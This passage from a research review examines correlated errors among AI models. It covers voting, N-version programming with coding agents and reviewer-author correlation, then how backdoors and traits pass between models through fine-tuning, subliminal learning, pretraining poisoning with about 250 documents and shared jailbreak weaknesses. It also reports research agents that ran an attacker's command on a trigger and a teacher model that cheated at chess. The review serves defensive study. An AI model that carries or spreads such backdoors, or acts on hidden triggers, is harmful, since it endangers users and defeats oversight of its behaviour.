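Jo and colleagues applied this to 72 models on the 14,042 HELM questions and to 451 models on 11,994 questions from Hugging Face. Most pairs of models appeared strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies, until they accounted for question difficulty. The correlations then shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. On this evidence, much of the apparent monoculture could simply be models succeeding on easy questions and failing on hard ones.

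Their other experiment points the opposite way. The method estimates how hard each question is only from the models' results, so if every model in the analysis fails a question, it treats that question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to resemble one another, they therefore found almost no excess correlation. As they added other companies' models, some of which could answer such questions, the similarity between OpenAI's models became visible. They saw the same effect with 57 simple models trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and they looked unconnected until other types of model were added to the analysis.

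The method can therefore miss uniformity when the models are too similar, because it cannot tell shared habits from hard questions. HELM's models may have this problem, and Jo and colleagues say that they cannot determine which explanation is right for them. The answer is clearer for the Hugging Face models, which are more varied. When Jo and colleagues allowed each model two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters that matched neither overall accuracy nor subjects such as mathematics. The clusters corresponded more closely to who had built the models and how, so some real monoculture appears to remain.

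Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any pattern of agreement. For example, a null model could give each question a hidden label listing which models will answer it correctly. Given the label, one model's result provides no further information about another's, so the models count as independent. Under this null model, even identical copies of one model would show no monoculture.

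The theorem means that analysts have to decide which explanations of agreement to build into their null model, but it does not make every measurement arbitrary. Jo and colleagues recommend basing that decision on an understanding of the models, not on the data, and then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable null models.

The right choice of null model also depends on how the answer will be used. A hospital that could ask doctors to stop sending faded faxes would want to separate difficulty from other causes. But if a phrase is hard for every supplier's model because it was missing from all their training data, a null model that allows for difficulty will exclude the kind of shared weakness that worries critics of monoculture.

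### Difficulty measured by people

One way to avoid this problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) does this with questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, so Kohli could use their disagreement to measure how hard or ambiguous it was. Nine models from seven families then answered 1,000 of the questions.

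The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent. On about half of these questions, the models reported a contradiction where most people did not.

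Kohli calculated how accurate a majority vote would be if the models erred independently within each level of question difficulty, and compared this with the vote's actual accuracy. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap with the questions divided into three levels, and 13.5% with ten. On two other sets of questions it explained more, but never more than about a third.

This is the best reply to Jo and colleagues' criticism, because the models' own failures cannot influence how people rate the questions. It also answers a question that Goel and colleagues left open, which is how much of the similarity between models comes from difficulty. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not account for the rise in similarity with capability, but their check addressed only that trend.

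Kohli's result is limited by its use of people's disagreement to measure difficulty. This is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a model, since a sentence can be obvious to readers and still confuse every model for the same reason. Calling this difficulty or monoculture is partly a choice of words, but either way it would be a reason to keep a person involved. The questions were also all about the relation between two short sentences, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best.

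### How often every model fails

A hospital cannot work out how often all its models would be wrong at once from the size of the excess correlation alone. In the Colombian law test, models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option, but all 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of questions.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 suppliers, including the leading models of June 2026. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in a benchmark's answer key would also count as a joint failure, because correct answers would be marked wrong.

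Multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it is. If 67 models guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly guess correctly. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without offering options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them. A hospital's agent also has to produce a date without a list of options.

Studies of decisions about people also find that models behave very similarly, but researchers agree less about the consequences. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate CVs and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case every firm was right to reject them. In another simulation, firms that used each supplier's latest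 model hired better people than firms that picked models at random. The latest models had more similar errors, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They found that the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the prompt changed. This is mildly reassuring for hospitals whose agents run on one model with different prompts, although enough variation to help on a borderline application may not be enough to correct a mistaken belief about an abbreviation.

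Because these results vary so much with the task, a hospital choosing a second model would learn most from testing it on its own letters. It could give both models the same sample and count the letters that both misread, without having to decide which null model is right. If there were none in a representative sample of 3,000, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. If there were some, the hospital could look at why. If those letters were illegible or ambiguous, it could change how doctors send them. If they were clear, it could try a third model built from different data, or have a clerk check that kind of letter.

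## Does using several models restore reliability?

A second model that shares some of the first one's errors can still catch the others. A hospital could have three models read each letter and use the date that most of them give, or have one model check another's work. Software engineers faced the same choice decades ago, with human programmers in place of models.

### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The finished programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Suppose each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a million:

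3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove a shared fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

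Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 127 expected if the failures had been unrelated, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This is probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. In a questionnaire, students who had worked separately named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult.

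Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. The experiment can reasonably be questioned because the programmers were students, and Shape of Code notes that people in later studies made far fewer errors. However, fewer errors would not make the remaining ones independent, and other researchers also found that separate programs failed together.

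The method stayed rare partly because N programs cost about N times as much to write as one. AI models have made the extra programs cheap to write, which has revived interest in the method.

### The same test with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations. Of these, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. Of the remaining 21, twelve did not deliver the required program, five crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer.

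On a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were unrelated. The worst program makes this 3.7-fold excess look milder than the tenfold excess of 1986, because a program that fails so often will fail alongside others many times by chance, which raises the expected number. The Rust programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected.

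Most of the joint failures came from a geometry mistake. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

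A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguous specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds its numbers. A clearer specification would fix this fault. The circle mistake is harder to prevent because the agents misjudged what the calculation required.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs.

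| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48 | 17,296 |
| Average failures per million tests | 387 | 131 |
| Never failed | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting cut the average by two-thirds. If failures had been unrelated, however, the groups would have averaged fewer than one failure per million tests.

The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. A vote goes wrong on these inputs whenever at least two of its three members come from those 18. The number of such groups is

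153 pairs × 30 other programs + 816 groups made up entirely of the 18 = 5,406

Only 46 other groups failed at all. Voting therefore removed nearly every fault unique to one program, but it could not remove faults shared by two of the three programs in a group.

Much of the drop from 387 to 131 also comes from the worst program, which contributes 218 of the 387. Without it, the averages would be about 173 for single programs and 123 for groups of three, a much smaller improvement. The larger drop still matters to a buyer who cannot tell beforehand which program is the worst. Codex was the only agent system whose programs never failed, so a single Codex program would have been as good as any vote. But nobody could have known this before the million tests.

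### How much of the possible gain voting captures

These figures come from a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among groups of three and five of the remaining programs.

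They measured redundancy effectiveness, the proportion of the gain expected from unrelated failures that voting actually delivers:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were unrelated − average reliability of its members)

Suppose three models each read 90% of letters correctly. If their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right on 97.2% of letters, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. If the majority is actually right on 93%, the gain is 3 points and the effectiveness is 3/7.2, or 0.42. Effectiveness is 0 when voting adds nothing and 1 when it works as well as it would with unrelated errors.

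| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness, groups of three | Effectiveness, groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Voting delivered less than half of the possible gain, and about a quarter when one model wrote every program. Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the prompt. Using five programs instead of three made almost no difference to effectiveness.

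Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. By the paper's own counts, only about 68% of the programs that survived screening passed every test, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.88, so the size of the change is more informative than the level. The calculation of what reliability would be if failures were unrelated treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard, so part of the shortfall may come from tests that are hard for all models. Jo and colleagues raised the same issue about measures of monoculture.

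The choice of models made a large difference. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked best with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their votes had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. High effectiveness shows that voting helped the group's members, but the group may still be less reliable than a single model.

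Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On a problem that involved deciding whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignoring how the values were arranged. Programs that fail on different tests can therefore share a fault, and new inputs could make them fail together.

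Contest problems have clear specifications and one correct behaviour, so Nogueira and colleagues regard them as a favourable case for independence. They did not use the strongest models available, and better ones might now solve many of these problems without a vote.

### When a vote loses to its best member

Other models besides GPT-OSS have also outperformed groups they belong to. The table compares majority votes with the best single voter on other kinds of questions.

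| Study and task | Voters | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Kohli, relation between two sentences (first set) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, relation between two sentences (second set) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, more plausible of two explanations | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, better of two answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

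The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers picked the best model after seeing the results. A hospital would have to test the models to find the best one, although a safety case requires such tests anyway.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when the weaker models make the same mistakes. Suppose one model is right on 95% of letters and two others on 85%. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 96.5%, which is better than any of the three alone. If the two weaker models always give the same answer, they always outvote the best one, and the majority is right on only 85%.

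Chen tested majority voting with every possible group of three from a set of 15 models. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on easier questions and 10 points less accurate on harder ones. But three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. On mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike, this advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

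Choosing among several models' answers can't help when all of them are wrong. Chen uses this to set an upper limit on what a group can achieve. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models failed on five (7.9%), so a method that always picked a correct answer when there was one would reach 92.1%. The best single model reached 82.5%. A group can fall far short of its limit even when the models rarely all fail together. In the Colombian law test, the limit was 98.4%, but the vote reached only 84.3%.

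Nobody has a good general way to find the right answer in such a group. Chen tried four methods that read a question and choose which model to ask. The best captured about 9% of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from zero. Another used GPT-5 mini to choose, and it picked the strongest model every time. Giving more accurate models more weight in a vote doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli found that established ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual votes and votes with independent errors. Using several models is more promising where software can recognise a correct answer, as it can when a program has a good set of tests. Extra models then provide more attempts, and the tests select one that works.

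Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine models, which counted as only about two independent ones, all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions in the first set and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so a hospital could expect fewer errors on clear letters. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

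### One model as author, reviewer and tester

A firm can also use a second model as a reviewer. Suppose the company behind the scheduling agent has one model write the agent's software, review the code and design the tests. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains how a flaw could pass every stage. Let b be the chance that the author introduces a flaw in a given task, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all tasks,

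proportion of tasks with a flaw that escapes = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the reviewer does worst on the same tasks as the author. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, and on these the author introduces a flaw 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of flaws. On the hard 10%, the author introduces a flaw 30% of the time and the reviewer misses 80% of flaws. The author then introduces flaws in 3.9% of tasks, and the reviewer's average miss rate across tasks is 17%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that flaws escape review in about 0.7% of tasks, but the true figure is 2.5%, because most flaws occur where the reviewer is weakest.

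Adding a tester with the same weaknesses lowers this only to 1.9%. If the three stages had been independent, it would have been 0.1%.

A firm could check for this problem by having its reviewer examine two sets of flaws, one made by the author and one planted by someone else. Ghanem's measure is the miss rate on the first set divided by the miss rate on the second. In the example, the reviewer misses 64% of the author's flaws and 17% of the planted ones, a ratio of about 3.8. A ratio of 1 would mean the reviewer and the author are independent.

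In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities without human help. This shows that AI can find many flaws introduced by others, but a model may be worse at finding flaws it introduced itself. Ghanem treats the claim that flaws pass writing, review and testing together as a hypothesis, because researchers have measured shared errors between pairs of programs or judges but not across all three stages. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models like themselves, which lends the hypothesis some support.

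Using a reviewer from another supplier should help, but the two models may have been trained on much of the same public code. Ghanem prefers ordinary software tools wherever they can do the job. A program that detects invalid use of memory does not share a language model's error patterns, and a mathematical proof does not depend on a model's plausibility judgements. However, both check only properties that someone has specified. If the firm's specification wrongly defines "review in six weeks" as any date within six weeks, the software can pass every test and still make bad bookings.

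Gorbett and colleagues studied a check that needs no answer key. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, one of its answers must be wrong. When two models accept both statements, they share an error that their agreement would otherwise hide. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models' text answers accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. A hospital could ask its models opposite questions about each date, but a model that consistently misreads an abbreviation would still pass.

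### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a far more optimistic claim in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system, from the company Lyzr, breaks work into small steps and has several models vote on each. The target is 3.4 errors per million steps, borrowed from the Six Sigma method of quality control in manufacturing. They conclude that eleven voters, each wrong 5% of the time, could meet this target even if their errors had a correlation of about 0.99.

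With a correlation of 0.99 the voters would nearly always be right or wrong together, so voting could hardly improve on a 5% error rate. The paper's own mathematics confirms this. Let p be each voter's error rate, P the error rate of the vote if errors are independent, and r the correlation between errors. The paper gives an upper bound for the vote's actual error rate:

error rate of the vote ≤ (1 − r)P + rp

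With eleven voters and independent errors, P is about 5.8 per million. For a correlation of only 0.1, the bound is therefore

0.9 × 0.0000058 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

This is 5,000 errors per million, nearly 1,500 times the target.

The mistake is in the formula for the highest correlation that the system can tolerate. If T is the target, the paper gives this as (p − T)/(p − P). Solving the bound for r actually gives

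highest tolerable r = (T − P)/(p − P)

The two expressions add up to 1, so the published formula gives how much independence the system needs. Eleven voters miss the target of 3.4 even if their errors are completely independent, because their result is 5.8. Thirteen voters would meet it only if the correlation were about 0.00005 or less.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, lower than the averages in the studies by Kohli and by Gorbett and colleagues. Even at 0.08, the upper bound for thirteen voters is about 4,000 errors per million. The real error rate could be lower. The bound also assumes that errors either all coincide or are all independent, which may not be true of real errors. The system may therefore still meet its target, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to.

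Another difficulty is that the system starts with five voters and adds more only when they disagree enough. Even if their errors are independent, at least four of the first five will be wrong about 30 times in a million. On a yes-or-no question their wrong answers will match, so the system will accept the error without adding more voters. This error rate alone is about nine times the target.

Patel and colleagues report that their system reached 3.4 errors per million in three business applications. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 error-free steps. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separate versions of life-critical software fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. Patel and colleagues acknowledge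 that voting cannot correct a bias that all the voters share. Their more modest result, that five voters, each with a 5% error rate, could together reduce the rate to about 0.1%, is correct for independent errors, but at a correlation of 0.08 their bound is about 0.5%.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Some of the earliest systems with two versions of a program switched to a fallback when the versions disagreed, instead of voting. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

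A hospital can do the same by sending a letter to a clerk whenever two models read it differently. In the earlier example of faded faxes, each model misread 10.8% of letters and both misread 5%. Comparing their answers would catch every letter that only one model misread, and any that both misread in different ways. The rate of undetected errors would fall from 10.8% to 5% or less. Clerks would have to check between 12% and 17% of letters. At 200 letters a day and two minutes each, that is about an hour's work a day. The hospital would also pay to run a second model on every letter, though that model could serve as a backup if the first supplier had an outage.

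How well it works to send disputed questions to a person depends on how often the models disagree. In Kohli's first set of sentences, sending every disputed question to a person would have flagged about 90% of the panel's errors, but people would have had to answer 68% of the questions. Adding models usually creates more disputes and costs more, but adds little independence. On average, five of Kohli's nine models provided 90% of the full panel's effective number of independent votes.

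Running the same model again can catch a slip that it doesn't repeat, and a different model can also catch faults peculiar to the first. Neither check will catch an abbreviation that both models have learned wrongly, because they will agree on the wrong date and the clerk will never see the letter. If the hospital knows about the abbreviation, a simple program can search for it and send those letters to a clerk. To find unknown ones, the hospital needs people to check some of the letters on which the models agree. Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own view before they see a model's answer, so the clerk should read the letter and write down a date first.

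## How far does one flaw or attack travel?

Agents built on the same model share its flaws from the start, and only the software around the model can limit the harm. Agents that run on different models can also share a flaw, because a firm may fine-tune a model that already has it, a developer may train a new model on a flawed model's outputs, or several developers may train on the same bad documents.

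### Fine-tuning a flawed model

Much of the research on inherited flaws uses backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor might book every appointment correctly, but delete the calendar when a message contains a certain phrase. Someone could publish such a model and wait for firms to build on it.

A firm may be able to remove the backdoor through its own fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a deliberate way to do this. The researchers took an agent with one backdoor and fine-tuned it to add a second, which they knew how to remove. In 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the others, 15 survived intact, 10 survived in part, and in 19 the old trigger set off the new behaviour. (These counts add up to 44, which would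 put the erased share nearer 62%.) Training the second backdoor away then removed almost all the surviving originals, although traces of the old trigger remained visible inside the model.

Those results come from one model with eight billion parameters, and from backdoors that the researchers planted by fine-tuning. Ordinary training can sometimes deactivate a backdoor too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) finds that two conditions may help a backdoor survive. The backdoor has to be strong to begin with, and the later training has to be compatible with it. The second condition is a problem for the scheduling firm, because fine-tuning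 on clinic bookings may not remove a behaviour that clinic bookings never involve.

Fine-tuned models also inherit accidental weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that prompts that defeat a pretrained model's safeguards work significantly better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts developed on unrelated models.

### Learning from a flawed teacher

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a distilled model, or student, can pick up more from its teacher than the teacher's outputs contain. They called this subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which a teacher instructed to prefer owls generated lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Subliminal learning occurred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

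*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to prefer owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by making the same shift, which also gives it the preference. In a different model, the same numbers are less closely tied to owls.

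Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits transfer in this way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on lists of numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Another teacher cheated in every game of chess against a computer. Its students, which were also trained only on numbers, cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. The researchers chose these traits as stand-ins for dangers that are harder to measure, such as a hidden loyalty to one person or government. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than finished text. A supplier has these probabilities for its own models, but a rival that copies its answers may not have them.

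Later experiments suggest that transfer does not require a shared base model but is much weaker without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) ran a larger comparison on small models. The table covers only students that clearly acquired the teacher's preference, meaning they scored higher than every student in a control group.

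| Teacher and student | Share of students that clearly acquired the preference | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of one family | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families | 14% | 2.5 points |

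Distillation is usually used to make a small model from a large one. On these figures, that carries less risk than using a model to write training data for its own next version. However, the medians hide some large exceptions. One student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect matters much in practice. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In their experiments, subliminal learning disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It generally also disappeared when they tested the student with different instructions from those used in training. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer with full fine-tuning. So did Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic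 Learning*, although in most of their runs it faded as training went on. Because the effect is real but unreliable, it is a poor tool for attackers, though still hard for a supplier to rule out.

Reading the training data is not enough to stop a teacher model's traits from passing to a student model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points after it trained on unrelated text from a teacher with that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. The paper suggests recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. Using several teachers also helps. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which transfer nearly vanished when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. But *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites other work in which traits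 crossed between model families and survived filtering and paraphrasing.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a way to find and block a transferred trait without knowing beforehand what it is. The method assumes that the teacher model shows the trait consistently across tasks, which may not hold for a backdoor. The tests covered only one model, which has seven billion parameters.

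An inherited trait can also affect a larger product that contains the student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students as the part of an image generator that reads the user's request. The generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often.

### Training on the same bad documents

Suppliers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training text to poison it. The largest models would then be the hardest to poison, because they train on the most text.

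In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the pattern holds for commercial models, one set of web pages could affect several suppliers' models at once, whatever their size, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

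Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and they did not check whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor would survive when models trained on partly poisoned text were turned into agents using only clean data. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The agent with 4 billion parameters did so at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts that contained the trigger. The figure was 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion, so the backdoor survived better in the larger models.

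These percentages make the attack look more reliable than it was. A success rate of only 8% per try would be enough to produce the 92.7%, and with another kind of trigger the figure was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues also used far more poison, 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), than Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues' attack still sometimes worked on the largest model with amounts close to 420,000 tokens.

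The poisoning did not show up on standard benchmarks, where the poisoned models with four billion parameters averaged 58.5% after their initial training and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The scheduling firm's 3,000 test bookings would not reveal such a backdoor either, unless one of them happened to contain the trigger.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found conditions under which adding clean data makes poisoned data more effective. They trained a student model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another model, instructed to answer in German, had written in reply to a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

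Similarly, suppose every letter a trainee clerk sees is urgent, comes from Dr Jones and concerns a scan. The trainee can't tell whether the urgency goes with Dr Jones or with scans. Non-urgent letters about scans from other doctors would show that it goes with Dr Jones. The student that saw only the poisoned lists seems to have linked German with lists of numbers, a link that has no effect in conversation. The clean lists moved the link to Michael.

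Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. If the clean examples match the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger and the trait, the share of the trait that the student shows is

1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the share is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match with the experiment is not independent support.

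They found the same pattern with a more worrying trait. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating in tests, each paired with an instruction to cheat. When given that instruction, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. Mixing in clean examples raised that rate to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed below 5%.

The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data but lacked its trigger. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In the cheating experiment, one set of general instructions still raised the rate of harmful answers, but only to 9.7%. The researchers tested only two small open models and a small image classifier, and they did not study pretraining. Their results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that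 the amount of clean data mixed in made little difference in their experiments. If a firm buys fine-tuning data and tests a model trained on that data alone, it can miss a backdoor that appears once it adds its own data.

### How many attacks it takes to break a group

If many models inherit the same weaknesses, an attacker needs fewer tricks to defeat them all. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* proposes a way to measure this:

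systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of the models / number of models

Suppose an attacker faces six models. The best attack defeats three of them, a second defeats two more, and a third defeats the last. The attacker needs three attacks to defeat all six models, which gives a score of 3/6, or 0.5, but only one to defeat half of them, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. A low score means that the models share weaknesses.

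The paper measured how many attacks it took to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request, before and after the models learned from the same teachers.

| Group | Original models | After learning from DeepSeek-R1 | After also learning from Claude Opus 4.6 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 | 47% |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 29% |

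In a group of ten small models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, the score for defeating 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5%. Testing each model separately would therefore have underestimated how much easier the group had become to attack.

These experiments don't show that sharing a teacher caused the whole drop. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards whoever the teacher is, and the paper has no comparison group of models taught by different teachers. The six original models had no safety training, so they are a poor guide to commercial products. The attacker also had full access to every model, which is realistic for open-weight models but not for closed ones. The scores are upper limits, since a better search might have achieved the same result with fewer attacks.

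### Is a shared flaw found and fixed sooner?

People who prefer a few well-guarded models can reply that a shared flaw has more users to notice it and one supplier to fix it. For ordinary errors, a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a thousand hospitals each make 200 bookings a day, a flaw spoils 1 booking in 100,000, and staff notice and report 1 spoiled booking in 20. On average, a flaw will spoil 20 bookings by the time it is first reported. If all the hospitals share the flaw, that takes about ten days. If each hospital's agent has a different flaw of the same severity, it takes about 27 years per flaw, and the spoiled bookings add up to 20,000 across all the hospitals.

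The calculation assumes that errors arrive gradually, that reports reach the supplier, and that the supplier's repair reaches every hospital. An attack breaks the first assumption. A backdoor gives no sign of itself until someone triggers it, and an attacker could trigger it at a thousand hospitals in one afternoon.

Inspecting the weights might reveal a backdoor before anyone exploits it, and one inspection would serve everyone who depends on the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that recovered the trigger in all 14 tests on ordinary backdoors, though it missed some backdoors that the researchers had disguised. Outsiders can inspect open weights themselves, but they depend on the supplier to inspect a closed model.

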